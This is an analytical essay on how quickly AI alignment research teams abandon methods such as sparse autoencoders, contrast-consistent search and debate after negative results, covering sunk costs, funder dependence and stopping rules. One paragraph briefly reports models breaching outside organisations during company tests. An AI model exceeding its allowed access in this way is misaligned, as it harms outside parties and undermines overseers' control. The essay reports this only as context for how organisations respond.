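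Grant databases have firm dates and amounts, but most grants go to organisations rather than to particular lines of research. The 2024 survey contains no public total for spending on SAEs, only the guess "Millions?". It lists EleutherAI's publicly announced funding as $2,642,273, and funding for separate work on detecting unusual behaviour in models as "some fraction" of that sum. Companies that pay their own researchers leave no grant record, so the databases omit most of the work on SAEs and much of the work on debate.

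Job adverts should give the earliest sign of a change, since an organisation has to hire people before they can publish, but they record only plans. MIRI, for example, gave up its programme within a year of announcing plans to hire more researchers for it. An advert for an interpretability researcher seldom commits the team to SAEs or probes, and a company that reassigns its existing staff doesn't need to advertise.

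### Failed replications in psychology

Psychology offers a rough standard for how much a damaging result usually changes researchers' behaviour. In 2015, a large project published attempts to repeat studies from leading psychology journals. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 of the original articles, all from 2008. Articles whose findings failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations on average compared with those whose findings held up, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited the attempt to repeat it.

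Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, which covers psychology, economics and general science journals. When later papers cited a finding that had failed to replicate, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

A team that changes its priorities within five or nine months is very quick by this standard, but the comparison makes alignment research look better than it should. A citation takes almost no effort and may only acknowledge earlier work, whereas a research programme takes up years of people's time, so its leaders have more reason to keep up with bad news about it. The alignment teams had also produced some of the damaging evidence themselves, while most psychologists who cited a failed study had probably never heard of the replication.

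A fairer comparison would track citations of the original CCS and SAE papers after the negative results. Those citations could easily have risen, because the field was growing and critics cite the work they criticise. Someone would have to separate the citing papers that rely on the method from those that question it.

### How quickly incidents move people

Companies can move much faster after a real-world incident than after a negative research result. In August 2026, Anthropic reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work within weeks of disclosing that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. That is more people than Arb Research's highest estimate for SAE research anywhere in 2025. For comparison, the DeepMind post of March 2025 had eight authors.

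Several differences help explain why effort moved faster after a breach than after a research method failed. A breach has victims, and customers and regulators will ask what the company has done about it. Executives can order the response themselves and have a fair idea of what it should involve, such as closing off the route a model used. When a research method fails, there may be nobody outside the team demanding a response, and the researchers often don't know what to try next. Product engineers can also start on security or reliability without first forming a new view of how alignment might work.

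The lag after an incident is also hard to measure, because a breach may happen some time before anyone notices it. The figure of 150 engineers comes from the company and doesn't show how long they will stay. The move would not appear in Arb Research's yearly survey, which does not cover security. Most of these engineers were not doing alignment research beforehand, so the move added effort to safety in a broad sense without taking any from a failed method.

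### Whether the results caused the moves

Alignment researchers often change subject, so a team that does so after a negative result might have done so anyway. One writer of the 2023 survey recalled that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. A move within three years of a bad result is therefore weak evidence that the result caused it. The researchers' statements from the time are more useful, as are comparisons with people who had the same evidence or who moved without any.

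Redwood's classifier is the clearest case of a negative result ending a project, because the team missed its own target and stopped. But it might have tried the fixes it had already thought of if it hadn't had a better project in sight.

The DeepMind team also said that results had changed its mind about SAEs, but its members had some doubts before most of those results existed. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, a collection of researchers' views from 2024, Nanda called SAEs very promising but not yet conclusively proven, and said that many of the top teams were focusing on them. The negative results seem to have settled a question that was already open.

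Meanwhile, two of the three directions the team chose in March 2025 had recently become more practical. One was interpreting models that write out their reasoning, which the 2024 survey dates to September of that year. The other was studying model organisms, and an anonymous researcher in the same 2024 collection said much better ones had become available. Even if SAEs had done moderately well, the team might have moved some people to these subjects, but it probably would not have told the rest of the field that it had invested too much in SAEs.

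Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire could read the same papers and kept using SAEs, so the negative results alone were not enough to make a laboratory cut back. The laboratories also wanted SAEs for different purposes.

For CCS, the new work by Burns and EleutherAI came too early to be a reaction to DeepMind's proof. The DeepMind researchers were reacting to the proof, and a proof has fewer alternative explanations than a run of mediocre scores.

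More capable models mattered most in MIRI's case, where the leaders feared running out of time and had no single experiment to react to. For debate, some of the 35 months may be due more to the departure of Barnes and Christiano, two of the people best placed to repair the method, than to the difficulty of the problem.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a fall in effort can be a misleading sign of negative results. The 2023 survey put the team at about 30 FTEs, with roughly $100 million of computing power. Weak-to-strong generalisation, one of its main projects, had an estimated 10 to 50 FTEs across the field in 2024 and 2 to 20 in 2025. The midpoints fall from 30 to 11, although the ranges overlap. Someone who had only the survey's figures might conclude that negative results had helped SAE research, and that weak-to-strong generalisation had suffered a worse, unreported one.

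The team's break-up in May 2024 is a more likely explanation, and Kahn's sources did not blame the break-up on a failed experiment. OpenAI lost the team's two leaders that year, along with John Schulman, who had led its alignment science work, and Lilian Weng, its vice president of safety systems. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment.

The survey was slow to reflect the change. Its 2024 edition still listed OpenAI's Superalignment agenda, with 10 to 50 FTEs, and named Jan Leike, one of the two leaders who had left. By 2025 Leike was running a team on scalable alignment at Anthropic. Arb Research now lists him under a heading whose outputs include *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rather than under weak-to-strong generalisation. That paper is also about getting good answers from a model when people cannot supply the labels, so at least some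 of the effort that seems to have vanished had only moved to another employer and been listed under another heading.

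## Sunk costs, team identity and funder commitments as reasons for delay

After a negative result, a team may carry on because it has already spent years on the method, because its members see themselves as specialists in it, or because a grant pays them to continue. Each of these reasons can delay a change that would have led to better research. But a delay can also be sensible, since learning a new subject takes time and a disappointing method sometimes recovers, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a team is just being stubborn.

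### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a team has already spent and can't get back, so it should not affect whether the team changes direction. The team should consider switching costs, which are what it would give up by changing direction now, such as the months its members would need to learn a new subject, the price of new tools, and skills that would no longer be useful.

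Suppose a team has produced 240 units of useful research over two years. If it stays with its method, it will produce 10 units a month. If it switches, it will produce nothing for three months and then 16 units a month. After t more months, the totals will be:

stay: 240 + 10t

switch: 240 + 16(t − 3)

The 240 is on both lines, so it cancels out. The totals are equal after eight months, so switching is better only if the team can keep going for longer than that. The time the team has already spent on the old method doesn't change the answer.

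In general, if the old method yields a units a month, the new one yields b, and the team loses d months while it learns, the break-even point in months is

T = bd ÷ (b − a)

| Monthly output after switching | Months lost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 8 months |
| 16 | 1 | 2.7 months |
| 12 | 3 | 18 months |
| 11 | 3 | 33 months |

The result depends heavily on how good the new method turns out to be, which is what the team knows least about. A team that expects only a small improvement may be right not to switch, even if everyone agrees that its current method is worse.

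Past spending can also leave something useful behind. Google DeepMind can't recover the computing power it used to train its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it still has the SAEs. Neel Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that such a tool is expensive to train, but researchers only have to train it once and can then use it cheaply many times. A laboratory that already has SAEs for its own models therefore has a better reason to keep using them than a laboratory that would first have to train its own.

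Nanda also told Wiblin that people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can move between subfields. He thought he would be much less effective outside interpretability, even ignoring what he had learned about it, because he is motivated by quick results and finds the field's problems beautiful. Losing that motivation would be a real reason not to switch, but the claim is hard to verify because a researcher who was merely attached to a subject would probably say the same.

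Switching research topics may be getting easier. Nanda said language models help newcomers more than experts because the models are good at explaining things. His latest group of junior researchers was notably more productive than earlier ones. He guessed that language models were the reason, but acknowledged that the group might just be unusually good. In the example above, cutting the learning period from three months to one moves the break-even point from eight months to less than three.

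### What it costs scientists to change subject

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs competitions for research on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for each. In *Scientist led or mission oriented?* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers looked at which scientists entered and how closely each topic resembled their earlier work. From their choices, he estimated that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing their research by 30%, a size of change that was common in his data. None of the NIH's usual types of grant pays that much.

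The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a small change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. The draft measured change differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

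Myers also tested whether the grants changed what people studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) adds that these grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

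These estimates don't separate switching costs from attachment. A scientist might want $4 million because the new work needs equipment and training, or because she loves her present subject and doesn't want to leave it. Either reason would keep her from applying. The figure also probably overstates the cost of changing direction in alignment research, much of which requires only a computer and a freely available language model.

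*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that new work had less impact the further it was from the researcher's earlier work. This makes caution about large changes of research direction more reasonable. But impact here reflects how much others use the work, and a researcher leaving a failed method may be right to accept less impact.

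Most teams in the alignment cases moved to closely related work. EleutherAI went from improving contrast-consistent search (CCS) to testing similar probes, and DeepMind's team stayed in interpretability. Only MIRI made a large change, from research to policy. High switching costs would produce this pattern, but so would researchers' attachment to their subject.

Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change their laboratories' focus. AI safety is a partial exception, because Open Philanthropy has offered grants for career development and transitions. These grants are one-off by default and go to individuals, so they would do little for an established team that needed to go three months without results.

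### Attachment to a method

When Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels reported that SAEs did not help with probing, they said they found the result discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". A few months earlier, they had published a more favourable account of the same line of work, but its findings did not hold up against stronger baselines.

Kantamneni and Engels said that promising results had at first tricked them. Their experience suggests how attachment to a method might delay bad news without anyone hiding it. A researcher who hopes that a method works may accept an encouraging result but check a discouraging one for mistakes. Kantamneni and Engels did not blame their hopes, and they eventually published a result they hadn't wanted.

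In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team wrote that it didn't particularly care whether anyone still called it a mechanistic interpretability team. It also admitted to sharing its field's bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. Giving up the name makes it easier to give up the associated methods. But the team still chose problems where its existing skills would give it an advantage. That is a sensible way to limit the effort of switching, but a team that didn't want to leave its field would do the same.

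The team credited Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, with being right about many of these points well before the team was. So the case for a more practical approach had been available inside the company for some time. Attachment may have made the team slow to accept it. The team's own explanation is that it could not have been confident in its conclusion about SAEs before testing them on practical tasks. This is plausible, because reconstruction scores, the measure it had relied on, kept improving.

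An organisation built around one method has more to lose if the method fails than a team inside a large company does. A start-up may have to find a new product and persuade customers and employees to stay. Goodfire's early products used SAEs, but the company sold interpretability in general, so it could take up parameter decomposition without changing its business. Concluding that interpretability itself was the wrong approach would be much harder for it. MIRI had defined itself by a problem rather than a technique, which may have made it easier to drop one programme after another.

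Loyalty to people can matter as much as loyalty to a method. In a comment on the December post, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability accused the field of "genius worship", citing its treatment of Chris Olah, one of its most prominent researchers. The critic thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and had already left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems for that reason.

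However, deference is hard to distinguish from reasonable trust. Researchers with a good record should influence what others try, and Anthropic's early papers on SAEs contained results that other groups could examine. Kantamneni and Engels worked under Nanda, whose team had made SAEs its main goal, and Nanda co-wrote the paper reporting their negative findings. In that case, at least, a prominent researcher's interest in a method did not stop junior colleagues from publishing evidence against it.

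In his essay *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls finding that he had strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI, and says he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was. The post was about companies, not research methods, but loyalty could just as easily make a researcher hesitate to criticise a colleague's favourite technique.

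Newcomers can keep a method going after experienced researchers have left it. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability probably attracts more than its share of people, partly because its puzzles are absorbing and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control. He knew of people still doing the kind of work popular three years earlier, such as studying how models carry out small algorithmic tasks, though he no longer considered such work very productive.

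### Grant terms and reliance on one funder

Short grants can make it rational to finish a project that nobody believes in any more. In a call for cybersecurity research, the AI Safety Fund, or AISF (2024), limited projects to one year and $600,000. Suppose that the team in the earlier example has such a grant and loses faith in its method after six months. With six months left, staying would produce 60 units and switching would produce

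16 × (6 − 3) = 48

so the team should stay. With 30 months left, staying would produce 300 units and switching 432.

A longer grant makes it worthwhile for a team to learn something new, provided that the funder allows a change of plan. If the grant is restricted to the original method, a longer term keeps people working on that method for longer. Long grants also prevent the funder from moving its money when the evidence changes. A funder could avoid much of this conflict by funding a team for several years and letting it change methods if it explains why.

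A promise of further funding may not make people feel secure. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants, one commenter advised anyone planning a major career change to first negotiate two or three years of funding or find a second funder, even if Open Philanthropy had said it would continue its support.

Much of the field depends on that one funder, now called Coefficient Giving. It made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. A grantee with no other source of income may be reluctant to report that its method has failed. Coefficient Giving reduced this risk in its 2025 call, but only for that call, by saying it would welcome projects that explained why interpretability methods failed.

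A large funder can also leave for reasons unrelated to results. Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to withdraw from several areas because it had expanded too quickly. It said that each new cause took its leaders a lot of time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Open Philanthropy described such heavy reliance on a single funder as a structural risk.

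Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was among those affected. Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that another funder agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The writer speculated that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. The affected researchers had to look for new money or new subjects, although nobody had shown that their methods were wrong.

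Funders know that leaving a field can harm it, which gives them a reason to wait. Grantmakers In Health, an organisation for health funders, warns that a badly managed exit can leave a field worse off than before the funders arrived. In *When Shift Happens*, Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026) discuss how funders can leave well. They accept that few funders will support one strategy indefinitely, and point out that funders leave for many reasons, including changes of leadership and budget.

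One common solution is an exit grant, which gives an organisation time to find other support. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research* reproduces an example from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given Future of Research, a group that works to improve how science is done, $300,000 over two years. It then focused less on science policy than it had expected, and no longer felt able to evaluate the group's work properly. It made a final grant of $150,000, equal to another year of funding at the old rate.

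An exit grant is meant to keep payments going after a funder has decided to leave, so the date of Open Philanthropy's last payment to Future of Research is too late a date for its change of mind. The last payment on an alignment research grant could be misleading in the same way. Protecting grantees is a plausible cause of delay, but it has no documented case, since none of the alignment funders discussed here has said that it kept paying for a failed method for that reason.

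### The risk of leaving too early

Ngo objected to DeepMind's December post because he thinks researchers are too ready to abandon hard questions. The post encouraged people to choose work by its likely effect on the safety of advanced AI and by their own comparative advantage. In a comment, Ngo argued that choosing work this way steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

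*What just happened?* adds a second objection, that arguments about impact are too flexible. The future could go in so many ways that a researcher can usually find one in which a favourite project is important. Ngo recalls a colleague at OpenAI who presented WebGPT, a project that let language models browse the internet, as alignment work, on the grounds that models might be more honest if they could look things up. Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If Ngo is right about how flexible these arguments are, asking researchers to justify their work by its impact won't protect them from attachment, because they can justify staying with a project or leaving it, whichever they already prefer.

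*The Field of AI Alignment* makes a related complaint about the whole field. It argues that most AI safety researchers choose problems that are easy to work on over those most likely to determine whether humanity survives, like people who look for their keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. On this view, a negative result can do damage by driving researchers from a necessary problem to one where they can publish more quickly.

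DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this criticism. They accepted that their approach might sacrifice breakthroughs for quick wins, and said they disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They wanted some of the field to continue such research, but expected curiosity-driven work to be more common than its value justified, because researchers enjoy it. They also thought many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

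Shah went further in his replies to Ngo. He thinks the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo called "marginalist" work, which reduces a risk step by step without a fundamental theory. He argued that if the outcome of AI development is still uncertain, many different measures, including practical engineering, should be able to improve it. He named AI control and monitoring models' written reasoning as work that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

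Ngo then clarified that he did not believe everyone would die unless someone first developed a deep theory of intelligence, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would depend on luck and that such work could also do harm. He considered only two parts of AI safety robustly good, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team the year before, and DeepMind was now giving up the most ambitious form of interpretability, so he had reason to see both decisions as losses.

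Much of this dispute is about which research is worth doing at all. Neither side offered a count to settle the narrower question of whether researchers usually leave too late or too early. DeepMind's team relied on its own experience, and Ngo relied on famous scientists who persisted and eventually succeeded. Scientists who persisted for decades and found nothing are harder to remember. Good ideas that someone dropped after a month are also harder to remember, because nobody knows what they would have led to.

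The history of debate as an alignment method partly supports Ngo's worry. After the 2020 result, a reasonable manager could have ended all work on the method, in which case the later proofs might not exist. The DeepMind team's regrets about its work on SAEs in 2024 partly support the team's own view. Both examples depend on facts that the managers could not have known at the time.

### Time limits, baselines and stopping rules

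DeepMind's main remedy is a time limit. Its researchers try to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. If they want more time, they should set a second limit, and extend the project more than once only if their findings help with a practical task. The team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project. It allows longer periods for slower research, such as designing new kinds of model, and lets people return to the same problem with a different method.

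The support for this rule is the team's own experience, and there is no comparison with similar teams that work without one. Its cost depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. Suppose that a good project has a 50% chance of producing an encouraging result in any two-week period. The chance that it produces none in two periods is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

so the rule would end a quarter of good projects. If the chance were only 10% per period, it would end 81% of them. Two weeks may be a reasonable limit for an experiment with an existing model, but it would be a poor one for a theoretical problem such as obfuscated arguments in debate, where the first published repair took almost three years.

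The rule also lets researchers choose the practical task after they have seen their findings, so someone determined to continue can look for a task on which the findings happen to help. DeepMind's team allows this because it doesn't want to discourage unexpected discoveries. A second test on a task chosen by someone else would make the check stricter.

The case for strong baselines is better. In the probing study, more than half of the SAE probes' wins on whole texts disappeared once ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Researchers who had stopped at the first comparison would have seen a reason to continue that wasn't justified. Choosing the baselines in advance makes this mistake harder to make, whatever the researchers hope to find.

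Comparisons with baselines can also be unfair to the new method. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post pointed out that they had tested every task on the same layer of the model. If that layer represented a concept poorly, an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues, while an SAE probe limited to a few units could not. The reply was that this probably made little difference but was a fair point in principle. A team could address such objections by asking someone who believes in the method to approve the comparison before anyone sees the results.

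A stopping rule states in advance which result will end a project. Redwood Research nearly had one for its injury classifier, because the target was so clear that its researchers could hardly avoid noticing they had missed it. They ended the project within months of the first results. MIRI published no comparable target for its 2017 programme and took about three years to give it up. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two organisations differed in many other ways and it is easier to set a target for a classifier than for a new theory of intelligence.

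Some teams have instead said what would lead them to resume work they had stopped. The DeepMind researchers who gave up on CCS listed the evidence that would change their minds, and the SAE team said it might return to basic research if others made significant progress on the main defects. Setting such conditions may make it easier to stop, because the decision no longer seems final. It also addresses part of Ngo's concern, as long as someone keeps checking whether the conditions have been met.

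Funders can make switching easier by paying a team's salaries during the months when it produces nothing. In the earlier example, a funder would pay three months of salaries to gain six extra units a month afterwards. Myers found that the effect of targeted grants faded after four to five years. That is discouraging for a funder that wants to change a biomedical scientist's whole career, but it matters less in alignment research, where a team's priorities can change within a year.
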